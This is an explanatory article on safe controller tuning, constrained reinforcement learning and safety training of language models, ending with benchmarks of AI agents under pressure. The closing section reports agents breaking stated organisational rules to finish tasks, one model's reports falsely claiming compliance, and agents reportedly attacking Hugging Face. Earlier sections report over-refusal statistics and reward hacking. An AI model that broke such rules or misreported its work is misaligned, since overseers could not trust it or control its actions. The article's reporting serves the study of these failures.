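The theorem for SafeOpt-MC guarantees that every test in a run stays within every limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The engineer can make δ as small as she likes, but δ doesn't include the chance that her assumptions about the machine are false. If she sets δ = 0.01 and is 80% sure of her assumptions, the theorem guarantees only about a 79% chance of a safe run.

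Most of the assumptions are needed to keep the true functions inside their confidence intervals, and the proof by Berkenkamp and colleagues relies on both ends of those intervals. If the true safety margin is below the lower end, the optimiser may run a dangerous test. If it is above the upper end, the optimiser may overlook an expander and stop too early, which reduces performance but does not compromise safety.

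### The bound on complexity

The width of the intervals depends on B, a bound on the complexity of the unknown function. Every kernel has its own space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains weighted sums of the kernel's bumps, f(a) = Σ c_i k(a, a_i), and the limits of such sums. The complexity of a sum is its norm:

‖f‖ = √(Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(a_i, a_j)).

The norm depends on both a function's height and its shape. With the kernel exp(−d²/8), a single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. Subtracting one bump from another of the same height, centred one unit away, gives a function with a peak and a trough about four units apart. If this function is scaled so that the peak is 3 and the trough is −3, its norm is about 4.9.

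With this kernel, the norm is never smaller than the function's largest value, so an exact score of 20 shows that B must be at least 20. But no set of measurements gives an upper bound on B, because the function may vary sharply between the tested settings. Even some simple functions, such as the straight line g(a) = 3 − a from the running example, have no finite norm unless the engineer restricts the search to a finite list of settings.

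Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of writing the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a value for the bound B. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), they conclude that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice if their safety depends on this bound.

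### Why engineers use a constant instead

The optimiser multiplies each standard deviation by a width factor, which earlier formulas wrote as β^(1/2) and many papers simply call β. Fiedler and colleagues give a valid version that a computer can work out after each test. If the model assumes the right noise level σ, it is

width factor = B + √(2 log(det(**I** + **K**/σ²) / δ)),

where det is the determinant of the matrix. Take B = 10, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a function whose assumed standard deviation is 1. After one test the factor is 14.3, so even at the tested setting the interval extends 1.4 on either side of the mean. With a factor of 2 it would extend only 0.2. If the true margin at that setting is 1 and the readings average out at that value, the optimiser needs three tests to confirm with the valid factor that the setting is safe, and one test with the factor of 2.

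Older versions of the factor were even harder to use because they contained large constants or quantities that are hard to calculate. Researchers have therefore fixed it at 2, 3 or 4, which also means they don't have to choose B.

Confidence intervals that extend 2 standard deviations either side of the Gaussian process's prediction do not guarantee safety for a whole run. They are wide enough only for a single prediction, and only if the constraint function resembles a typical draw from the Gaussian process. The search also makes errors more harmful, because it tries settings where the interval's lower end is above the safety threshold of zero, and these include settings where the model overestimates safety.

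### How often the constant fails

Fiedler and colleagues measured the problem on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements and computed intervals with a factor of 2. On average, the function fell outside its interval at one or more points in 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the intervals must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. Fiedler and colleagues describe taking measurements from only a quarter of the range they checked, so some of the misses may have been far from any data.

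An interval can fail to contain the function without causing a safety violation, so they also ran 10,000 complete searches per function, each with 20 tests. The table includes LoSBO, their own algorithm, which doesn't use these intervals for safety. Final performance is how far the search got from the safety threshold towards the function's maximum, as a share of that distance.

| How the optimiser judged safety | Searches that never started | Searches with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
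|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width factor fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

When B is too low, the average violation rate looks acceptable, at just under the chosen δ of 1%. But an engineer with only one machine would break the limit in about one run in seven if its function were the worst of the 100. Choosing a very large B for safety doesn't solve the problem, because at twice the correct value, two in three searches never got started.

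These functions were artificial, and some may have been bumpier than a real machine's response, so the percentages don't predict accident rates on hardware. But they show that a factor of 2 can fail badly even when the kernel and the Lipschitz constant are right.

### When the kernel is wrong

An engineer who leaves out the Lipschitz constant relies on the kernel's length scale instead. In the running example, with a length scale of 2, the optimiser certified settings up to about 1.94 after one exact test at a = 1. If she had assumed a length scale of 8, it would have certified settings up to 4.78 after the same test, although the true limit is 3, because a single good result would carry a lot of weight in the model's predictions for distant settings.

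Fiedler and colleagues found safety violations when they made the length scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs but only 9.43% of runs on the worst function, which can't both be right because the worst function's rate can't be below the overall rate. A length scale five times too short made the search perform worse. Using the wrong kernel family with the right length scale made almost no difference.

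According to Stenger and colleagues, Wischnewski and colleagues reported safety violations on a real autonomous racing car in 2019 and traced them to badly chosen kernel settings. Refitting these settings to a few results during the search can make the model overconfident, so many researchers now fix them beforehand, usually with short length scales. They still need a way to choose the values.

### Certifying from the slope alone

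The remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose, LoSBO, is short for "Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation". It uses the Gaussian process only to decide which certified setting to test next. To certify a setting at a distance d from a test with result y, it requires

y − E − L × d ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error and h is the threshold, or zero for a separate constraint. This is the usual Lipschitz test, with y − E, the lowest possible true value at the tested setting, in place of the lower end of the interval. If L and E are correct and the starting settings are safe, every test is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The engineer can then adjust the width factor freely, because a bad choice can only slow the search.

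Suppose a test at a = 1 in the running example returns a margin of 1.95, with L = 1 and errors of at most 0.1. LoSBO certifies settings up to a = 2.85, where the true margin is 0.15. Closer to the safety limit, where the true margin is below 0.1, a measurement error can push the reading below zero even though the setting is safe, and someone may stop the machine unnecessarily. To prevent such false alarms, Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling the error bound E. LoSBO would then certify settings only up to a = 2.75.

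LoSBO's results are the best of the five in the table, but it was given a valid L, which is the hardest thing for it to obtain in practice. The researchers knew each function, so they could calculate its steepest slope and add 10%. A real engineer has to get L from physics or a good simulation, because any tests on the machine to estimate it would themselves have to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues accept that engineers must judge the assumption case by case, but argue that a limit on how fast a quantity can change is at least easier for them to interpret than a norm, which has no practical meaning to them.

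There is also no proof that the algorithm finds the reachable optimum. Its inventors suspect it would fail to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they met none in their experiments. Menn and colleagues have since used it to tune a car's steering controller.

### Noise with occasional large errors

LoSBO assumes that measurement errors never exceed a known size. SafeOpt usually assumes that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution of known width, and that the noise is the same at every setting. Real sensors can break both assumptions. Suppose a camera briefly loses track of a drone, and the measured margin at a = 2.5 is 1.5 when the true margin is 0.5. With L = 1 and E = 0.1, LoSBO would add settings up to a = 3.9 to the safe set because of that one reading, and they would stay there for the rest of the run.

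*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) replaces the assumption about the shape of the noise with a computer simulation of it. Before each test, its algorithm draws many noise values from the simulation and takes the largest as a bound. If it draws m values, the probability that more than a fraction ν of future noise values exceed the bound is at most (1 − ν)^m. With ν = 0.1 and a total risk of 0.001 that the bounds are too low, it needs 71 draws before the first test and 171 before the 200th. The algorithm uses these bounds to set the width of the confidence intervals and otherwise works much like SafeOpt.

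One test compared intervals based on simulated noise with the usual intervals, on a problem whose noise grew with the setting a and was sometimes very large. The usual intervals led to a safety violation and the simulation-based ones didn't. However, the usual method was set to expect a noise level of 0.00001, while at a = 0.5 the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.11. An error that large would make the usual intervals far too narrow even if the noise were normally distributed. The simulation-based method would also fail if the engineer simulated the wrong noise.

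In a simulation of a Franka robot arm, the algorithm tuned two parameters over 200 tests without a violation, although the best scores lay where the safety margin was small. The intervals still depend on the norm, which Tokmak and colleagues set to 1 in all their experiments. With ν = 0.1, the theorem allows up to a 10% chance of failure, ten times the δ that Fiedler and colleagues used.

### Sampling whole functions

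*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) removes the norm as well. The engineer describes what the unknown function might look like by choosing a set of basic shapes and a random rule for combining them. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It draws a random function from this description, and a random error for each past measurement.
2. It subtracts the errors from the measurements and changes the function as little as possible to make it pass through the corrected values.
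3. It repeats this many times.
4. At each setting, it takes the lowest and highest values among the sampled functions as the ends of the interval.

The basic shapes can include sudden jumps, which Lipschitz methods can't handle. The number of sampled functions needed before each test grows with the number of settings. For 100 settings, one objective and one constraint, the basic version of the theorem would require roughly 4,600 at ν = 0.1 and 99.9% confidence. The paper also describes a variant that may give tighter intervals.

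In an experiment on a real Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a rotating horizontal arm, the algorithm found a much better controller than the initial one in 20 tests without violating the safety constraints.

The guarantee assumes that the machine's true function is a random draw from the engineer's description, so it limits only the risk averaged over all the functions she might have faced. The second row of the table shows that this average can be low even when the risk for the worst function is high. If the description leaves out some behaviour of the machine, such as a resonance at certain settings, more sampling won't reveal it.

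### Unsafe starts and machines that change

If a setting in the initial safe set is in fact unsafe, the first test of it may cause an accident. Even if it does not, a bad measurement will not remove the setting from the safe set in SafeOpt or LoSBO. SafeOpt initially sets the lower end of the interval at each starting setting to the safety threshold and never lowers it, and LoSBO never removes any setting. If an engineer wrongly lists a = 4 as safe in the running example, both algorithms may return to it after measuring a margin of −1. The engineer needs a separate rule that stops the search when a result contradicts the starting assumption.

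A machine that wears out causes a similar problem. Suppose the limit in the running example starts at a = 3 and falls by 0.02 with each test. After 20 tests it is at 2.6, but a setting of 2.8 that the optimiser certified at the start is still in the safe set. If the engineer knows the rate of wear, she can subtract 0.02 from each old measurement for every test run since it was taken, so that a setting eventually drops out of the safe set unless new measurements support it.

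Stenger and colleagues describe two general approaches to optimising a machine that changes over time: modelling the change, or discarding old data. Discarding data shrinks the set of settings judged safe and may leave only the starting settings, which may have become unsafe. Of the 110 hardware studies in their survey, 16 used safe exploration, and only two of those allowed for a changing machine.

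Most hardware studies fix both the kernel settings and the width factor. Stenger and colleagues say an important next step is to show, outside laboratory demonstrations, how an engineer could determine these values before the search. They also want researchers to distinguish more clearly between guaranteed safety and cautious exploration. By that standard, a search with a width factor of 2 is cautious exploration, however well it has worked so far.

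### Crossing a gap with a backup controller

Some researchers have changed what they require of the guarantee. The GoSafe algorithm can search beyond a region of unsafe settings by switching to a backup controller during a test. GoSafeOpt, which Sukhija and colleagues published in 2023, extends this method to machines whose state has many dimensions, such as the Franka robot arm.

While it tests certified settings, GoSafeOpt records the states that the machine passes through, such as its positions and speeds. If a run was safe, it was also safe from each of those states onwards, so its setting can serve as a backup there. The algorithm then tries a setting outside the safe set and checks at every time step whether a backup is still within reach. A backup whose safety margin is at least ℓ will work if

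ℓ ≥ L_x × (distance to the recorded state + Δ),

where L_x bounds how fast the margin changes with the state and Δ is the furthest the state can move before the next check. With ℓ = 0.6, L_x = 2 and Δ = 0.05, the trial can continue while the machine is within 0.25 of the recorded state. If the checks are half as frequent, Δ doubles and the distance falls to 0.2.

If no backup passes the check, the algorithm switches to the best available one and marks the trial as failed. If the run finishes without a switch, the new setting is safe and the search can continue around it. In the earlier example with a gap between 4.4 and 5.5, this could raise the best score from 8 to 12.

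The guarantee now covers what the machine does during a test and no longer covers the setting itself, which might have caused a crash without the backup. The engineer also needs values for L_x and Δ. If a gust of wind moves a drone further than Δ between two checks, the switch to the backup can come too late.

### Accepting a fixed rate of violations

Conformal methods set their margins of error from how wrong past predictions turned out to be, so they don't need a correct model. The simplest version assumes that new cases resemble old ones. An optimiser breaks this assumption because, by design, it tries options unlike those already tested, so conformal methods for optimisation become more or less cautious as results come in. Avery and colleagues used a method of this kind for the trial of a new treatment.

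In a simple version, the engineer picks a target violation rate α, such as 5%, and a step size η. The optimiser raises its width factor by η(1 − α) after a violation and lowers it by ηα after a safe test. While the factor is above a cap C, the optimiser tests only a setting known to be safe.

Suppose there are V violations in T tests. The rises and falls add up to η(V − αT), and the factor can never end more than η(1 − α) above the cap. If it started at c, it follows that

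V ≤ αT + (C − c)/η + 1 − α.

With α = 0.05, c = 2, C = 4 and η = 1, there can be at most 7 violations in 100 tests and 52 in 1,000. To guarantee no more than 5 in 100, the engineer can run the same rule with a target of 2%. The guarantee holds for any function and doesn't depend on choosing the right norm, Lipschitz constant or kernel, but it does require a safe fallback setting and a reliable way to detect violations.

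The optimiser only gets feedback that its choices are too risky when one of them breaks the safety limit, so the method can't guarantee zero violations while it is still exploring. The violation count also ignores severity, so five slightly uncomfortable treatments out of 100 count the same as five serious injuries.

### Someone has to choose what to measure

All these guarantees apply to the quantities the engineer measures, which may not be the harm she wants to prevent. The drone's angular velocity was only a sign of danger. Like a minimum performance level, a limit on such a sign can fail when a dangerous setting gives a better reading than a safe one.

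Suppose a motor fails when its winding, the coil inside, gets hotter than 120 degrees, but the only sensor is on the casing. Under a steady load, the winding reaches 85 degrees and the casing 70. Short bursts of current heat the winding to 130 but leave the casing at 50, because the heat takes time to spread. Any limit on the casing temperature that allows the steady load also allows the bursts. If the bursts also made the machine overshoot its target, a minimum performance requirement might have excluded them, and would then have protected the motor better than the separate temperature constraint.

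A measurement used as a stand-in for harm can also become less reliable as the optimiser searches. Engineers usually trust such a measurement because it gave good warning with the controller settings they have already used. The optimiser looks for different settings, where the measurement may no longer track the harm.

A missing constraint is harder to notice than a poorly chosen one, because the data contain no sign of it. Adding a constraint can also move the search towards a harm that nobody listed. After Berkenkamp and colleagues limited the drone's angular velocity, the search moved to higher damping, which was harmless in that case. If high damping had worn out the motors, the new limit would have made that damage more likely.

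Stenger and colleagues recommend looking at the machine's full motion as well as its scores to check that a tuned controller behaves as intended. An operator who watches the tests can also stop one that looks dangerous and record it as a failure, even if it broke no listed limit. Some methods can learn from such yes-or-no results. Stopping tests this way catches harms that nobody anticipated, but only after a test has begun to go wrong.

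### Limits that are too tight

An engineer who doubts her sensor or her model may tighten the limit to be safe. In the running example, moving the limit from a = 3 to a = 2 lowers the best safe score from 21 to 16. Moving it below a = 1 would rule out the setting the search starts from, so the search couldn't begin.

Tightening the limit doesn't make up for a poor proxy either. To exclude the bursts of current, the engineer would have to set the casing limit below 50 degrees, which would also rule out the harmless steady load that brings the casing to 70. A sensor on the winding would let her forbid the bursts and still allow the steady load.

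Separate precautions also add up. Suppose she tightens the limit in the running example by 0.5 in case the sensor is slightly off, and LoSBO subtracts another 0.2 for noise. If the readings happen to match the true margins, the search stops at a = 2.3, where the score is 17.71 instead of 21. If whoever set the limit had already included a margin for sensor error, part of that loss comes from guarding against the same error twice.

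## How is safety separated from reward when training AI systems?

An engineer can tune a controller with two gains in a few dozen tests, but a neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, too many to certify one setting at a time. Developers who want to keep safety separate from performance therefore need other methods.

Most of these methods belong to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a rule called its policy, π. The developer runs the agent through many episodes, each of which might be one trip across a room, and adjusts the policy to raise the total reward per episode. The policy takes the place of the setting a, and the expected total reward takes the place of f(a).

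### A budget for costs

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of such a task. What happens next depends only on the current situation and action, plus chance. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step returns a cost as well as a reward, and the developer sets a budget d for the total:

maximise the expected total reward of π, subject to (expected total cost of π) ≤ d.

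Written as a safety constraint, this is g(π) = d − (expected total cost) ≥ 0. In the simulated running tasks in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it exceeds a speed limit. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and the budget d is 25, so the robot may break the speed limit for an average of up to 25 steps per episode.

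### Training with an adaptive multiplier

The usual way to train under a budget is to subtract the cost from the reward with a weight λ, the multiplier, and to adjust that weight during training:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Adjust the policy to earn more of (reward − λ × cost).
3. Set the new λ to the old λ + step size × (average cost − d), or to zero if the result is negative.
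4. Repeat.

Zhou and Ji's tuning method adjusts its weight in the same way. Suppose the budget is 25, the step size is 0.02 and λ starts at zero. Suppose also that cutting a corner earns the robot 2.5 points of reward but adds 2 units of cost.

| Round | λ | Average cost | New λ | Corner's value at the new λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 45 | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 20 | 1.3 | −0.1 |

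In the first round the cost has no weight, so the robot cuts the corner whenever it can. After the second round, cutting the corner lowers the score, and the policy starts to do it less. By the third round the robot is under its cost budget, so the multiplier falls slightly. If the multiplier keeps falling and drops below 1.25, cutting the corner becomes worthwhile again.

The cost of an action may arrive many steps later, so the developer usually trains two extra networks, called critics. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one critic estimates future reward and the other estimates future cost. Comparing an action's expected cost with the usual cost in that situation shows whether the action was riskier than normal.

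The method is appealing partly because step 2 is ordinary reinforcement learning with an adjusted reward, so developers can reuse existing algorithms. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) states that, with unlimited data, the procedure converges to the best policy within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming point out that, with neural networks, it doesn't guarantee that even the average cost stays within the budget.

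### What an average limit allows

SafeOpt-MC tries to keep every test safe, while multiplier training is much less strict. In the example, the first two rounds of multiplier training averaged 75 and 45, above the limit of 25. Overshoots like these do no harm in a simulator but could wreck a real robot.

Even after training, the limit applies only to the average cost per episode. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with a cost of zero in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. They therefore also measure the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, which here is 100.

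They applied this measure to five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, running 100 episodes for each trained policy. In the worst tenth of episodes, the safety cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. But in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the average across all episodes was also over budget, at 47 to 87. The remaining combination met the budget with an average of 19, but averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. It earned a reward of 2.9, while the best algorithms earned about 25. The results are therefore stronger evidence that these algorithms exceed their budgets than that meeting the budget on average hides bad episodes.

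Tetteh and Fleming found that tightening the constraint didn't help on the navigation task they studied most closely. They tried four kinds of stricter method, including some that responded directly to the worst episodes. As each method penalised cost more heavily, the reward fell towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes still had a cost of about 130 or more. On two of the running tasks, however, several methods brought the worst tenth within the cost limit and kept a high reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differed because of what the policies could already do. The running robots often produced episodes that were both safe and rewarding, whereas in navigation the safe episodes were either rare or achieved little.

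### Staying safe throughout learning

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) brings reinforcement learning closer to safe tuning. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy that the developer already knows to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or old data. This prior policy plays the same role as the initial safe set in safe tuning.

During each real episode, SOOPER keeps a running total of the cost. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent took that action and the prior policy then took over. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes control. Suppose the budget is 25 and, for simplicity, later costs count as much as early ones. If the agent has accumulated a cost of 10 and the estimate is 12, the sum is 22 and the agent takes the action. If it has accumulated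 14 and the estimate is 13, the sum is 27 and the prior policy takes control.

The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever SOOPER's model of the environment is uncertain. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks and SOOPER has to fall back on the prior policy less often.

The agent trains inside the learned model between real episodes. An imagined episode ends when the prior policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have collected from there. It therefore learns to avoid the takeover whenever it can get more reward without it. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, so one training objective both improves the policy and enlarges the range of behaviour that SOOPER can treat as safe. StageOpt and similar methods do these in separate stages.

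Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning and the regret per episode shrinks towards zero. An unlucky episode can still exceed the budget, because the guarantee covers only the expected cost. Like SafeOpt's, the proof assumes that the Lipschitz constants and a bound on the norm are known. The implemented version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, so the experiments test how the method performs but do not test the theorem.

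In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the prior policy on slightly wrong dynamics and then continued training on the true ones. SOOPER was the only method, among rivals that included ordinary multiplier training, to meet the safety constraint throughout learning on every task. It also performed at least as well as any rival that met the constraint. The researchers then trained a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the prior policy's reward and met the constraint throughout.

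They also argue that separating cost from reward prevents "reward hacking", in which an agent earns a high reward through harmful behaviour. This can only work for harms that the cost function records.

### Separate labels for language models

Developers can treat each of a language model's responses as an action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts which response people prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

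If annotators give only one verdict when comparing responses, it has to cover everything people care about, so they must decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful than a refusal but far more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge the two separately. Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

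From the helpfulness rankings, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model. From the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, they trained a cost model, whose output C is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The model's probability that a response is harmful is

1 / (1 + exp(−C)),

so C = 2 means about 88% and C = −2 about 12%. The labels fix where zero lies, and the rankings order the responses on either side of it. When the researchers used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost instead, training made the model harmless much less efficiently.

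"Safe RLHF" scores the harmfulness of each response as a cost, C, separate from the reward for helpfulness. The goal was C ≤ 0 for every response, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so the method limits the average cost, using a multiplier that adjusts the weight on cost during training. The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. From the second round onwards, they also attacked the model with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original.

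The new attack prompts contributed to that fall, so it doesn't measure the effect of separation alone. Two comparisons measure that more directly. In the first, annotators agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, but on only 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. Training on the single preference made the model more helpful but improved its harmlessness far less. In the second, Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, in place of the adaptive multiplier. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the two middle weights, 1 and 2, also did worse than Safe RLHF.

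#### How much do helpfulness and harmlessness conflict?

Dai and colleagues describe the two aims as often contradictory, but measurements on whole sets of prompts show a weaker conflict. In *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of this kind, the helpfulness reward had no significant correlation with the safety label. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports how often judges preferred each trained model to the model it started from:

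| Training method | Preferred for helpfulness | Preferred for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| The 2026 paper's own method, PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% |

Training for helpfulness alone made the model somewhat more harmless, and adding a separate cost improved both qualities. These figures are averages, which can hide a sharp conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness on some prompts. A good answer to a recipe request is both helpful and harmless, but the most helpful answer to a request for a weapon is also the most harmful.

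#### When safe answers offset harmful ones

A limit on average cost lets very safe responses make up for harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes, even though the second response is harmful.

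They fix this by counting only the positive costs. The first response then counts as 0 and the second as 5, so the average is 2.5 and the model fails. The average reaches zero only when no response is harmful. The multiplier rises, up to a cap, as long as any harmful responses remain. The model is trained only for helpfulness on responses that are already safe.

They compared this method, RePO, with Safe RLHF on two small models. The table gives the share of safe responses according to the cost model and according to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

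| Model | Training | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | basic instruction training | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO did better by both measures and also scored higher for helpfulness. The cost model's percentages are probably too favourable, because the same cost model supplied the training signal. GPT-4 judged answers to a largely different set of prompts, which may also explain part of the gap between the two columns. Even so, it rated more than a quarter of the best model's answers unsafe.

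### Refusing harmless requests

A model can satisfy any limit on harmful content by refusing everything. The helpfulness reward discourages this, but the limit itself does not. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, contrast "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?". Models often refuse questions like the second because they resemble the first. Kim and Kim trace part of the problem to stock refusal phrases in safety training data, which encourage a model to react to surface features such as the word "shoot". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that models learn to associate refusal with harmless wording that appeared in harmful training prompts.

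*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) measured how further safety training affected an already safe model. Its share of safe responses rose from 96.00% to 97.04% on one set of prompts and from 85.95% to 94.22% on another, but its accuracy on a test for unnecessary refusals fell from 91.84% to 80.67%. With a more standard way of choosing the training examples, safety reached 100%, but accuracy on the refusal test dropped as low as 51.82%.

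If unnecessary refusal is also a harm, developers can set a separate limit on it. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) required a small model to have a high probability of refusing each unsafe prompt and a low probability of refusing each safe one. Within those limits, the model had to stay as close as possible to a helpful reference model. Each training example had its own multiplier, so a difficult prompt could receive a heavy penalty without making the model more cautious elsewhere.

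The trained model refused all the unsafe test prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. With an average limit or one of the other methods Hounie and colleagues tested, the same refusal rate reduced the win rate by 9%. In a search-ranking task, neither a stricter average limit nor a larger fixed penalty removed the worst violations, because both mostly improved examples that were already close to passing. When every example has its own limit, a single mislabelled prompt can create a limit the model cannot meet. The researchers therefore also tested a version that can loosen individual limits but incurs a penalty for doing so. This version recovered some performance but refused fewer unsafe prompts.

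### The case for one combined reward

Training safety separately from reward requires more models and more tuning. Ordinary RLHF typically uses four networks: the model in training, a frozen copy to stop it drifting too far, the reward model and a critic. Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a second critic, and its multiplier also needs tuning. *BSO* (2026) describes a simpler alternative called SafeDPO, which reverses the preference in the data whenever people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. The developer then trains the model directly on the corrected comparisons, without a reward model, a cost model or a multiplier. SafeDPO still needs separate safety labels, but it uses a single training objective.

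In a comparison by Hounie and colleagues that included SafeDPO, a classifier judged 45% and 47% of SafeDPO's responses harmless in the two settings listed, against 96% for their own method. The results varied by 20 to 30 percentage points between runs, and developers of a rival method ran the test, so the comparison doesn't establish how much safety is lost with the simpler training.

A second argument is that harm depends on context in ways that a fixed budget handles badly. Suppose developers allow harmful answers to 2% of all requests, and 4% of the training requests are dangerous. The model meets the budget even if it gives a harmful answer to half of the dangerous requests. If 40% of users' requests are later dangerous, the same behaviour produces harmful answers to 20% of all requests. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026)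 makes the related point that limiting expected cost to one fixed threshold doesn't directly express whether each request stays within its budget.

A limit on every response avoids that problem but rules out sensible exceptions. Suppose one answer has a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.5, and another has a reward of 1 and a cost of −0.5. A cost limit of zero forces the model to choose the second. A combined reward that subtracts twice the cost favours the first, by 9 points to 2. The combined reward leads to the better choice if the cost reflects a blunt tone, but the limit does if the cost reflects partial instructions for making a poison.

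Combining the scores doesn't supply the missing context, though. A model still has to distinguish a photographer's question from a would-be murderer's, and a cost model can learn to do that as well as a reward model can. The need for context is therefore a stronger argument against crude budgets than against measuring safety separately.

### Do agents keep to limits stated in words?

People who use AI agents for office work rarely set a numerical safety limit. They state limits in words, in an instruction or a company handbook, and rely on the agent to obey them even when they conflict with the task.

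*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models under pressure to reach a performance target. In some versions of each scenario the agent was told to achieve the outcome, and in others it only had an incentive to do so. Violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in at least a quarter of cases. Some models later judged their own actions unethical.

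*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) varies where the rule appears. It has seven fictional organisations with staff directories, documents, chat and work tools, and 97 scenarios in which the agent can't fully complete its task without breaking a rule. In one, a research grant payment needs two signatures and has only one. The agent should do what the rules allow, then stop and report. Sometimes the user states the rule in the instruction, and sometimes it appears only in an internal document that the task points to.

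The researchers also varied the pressure to finish. In the persistent version, the instructions told the agent not to stop until the work was done, and an automatic message sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. These are the average violation rates for 12 open models:

| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
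| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under persistence, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting. With document rules and persistence, violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, so giving an agent a goal does not inevitably lead it to break the rules.

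Neither benchmark shows which part of training causes the violations. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents give more weight to a rule that arrives as an instruction than to one they find in a document. They also cite OpenAI's August 2026 report on its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents had been trained to persist and increasingly turned to forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve. *Unfinished-Bench* used prompts and automatic messages to make agents persist, relied on a single software framework and included no proprietary models, so its rates may not apply to agents trained to persist.

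The benchmark uses one program to check whether the agent met the goal and another to check whether it changed anything it should have left alone. Agents could fully complete these tasks only by breaking the rules, so a score based on completion alone would have favoured those that did. The agents' own reports could not replace the second check, since the final report falsely claimed compliance in 12 of 20 sampled violations by one model, Gemma 4 26B.
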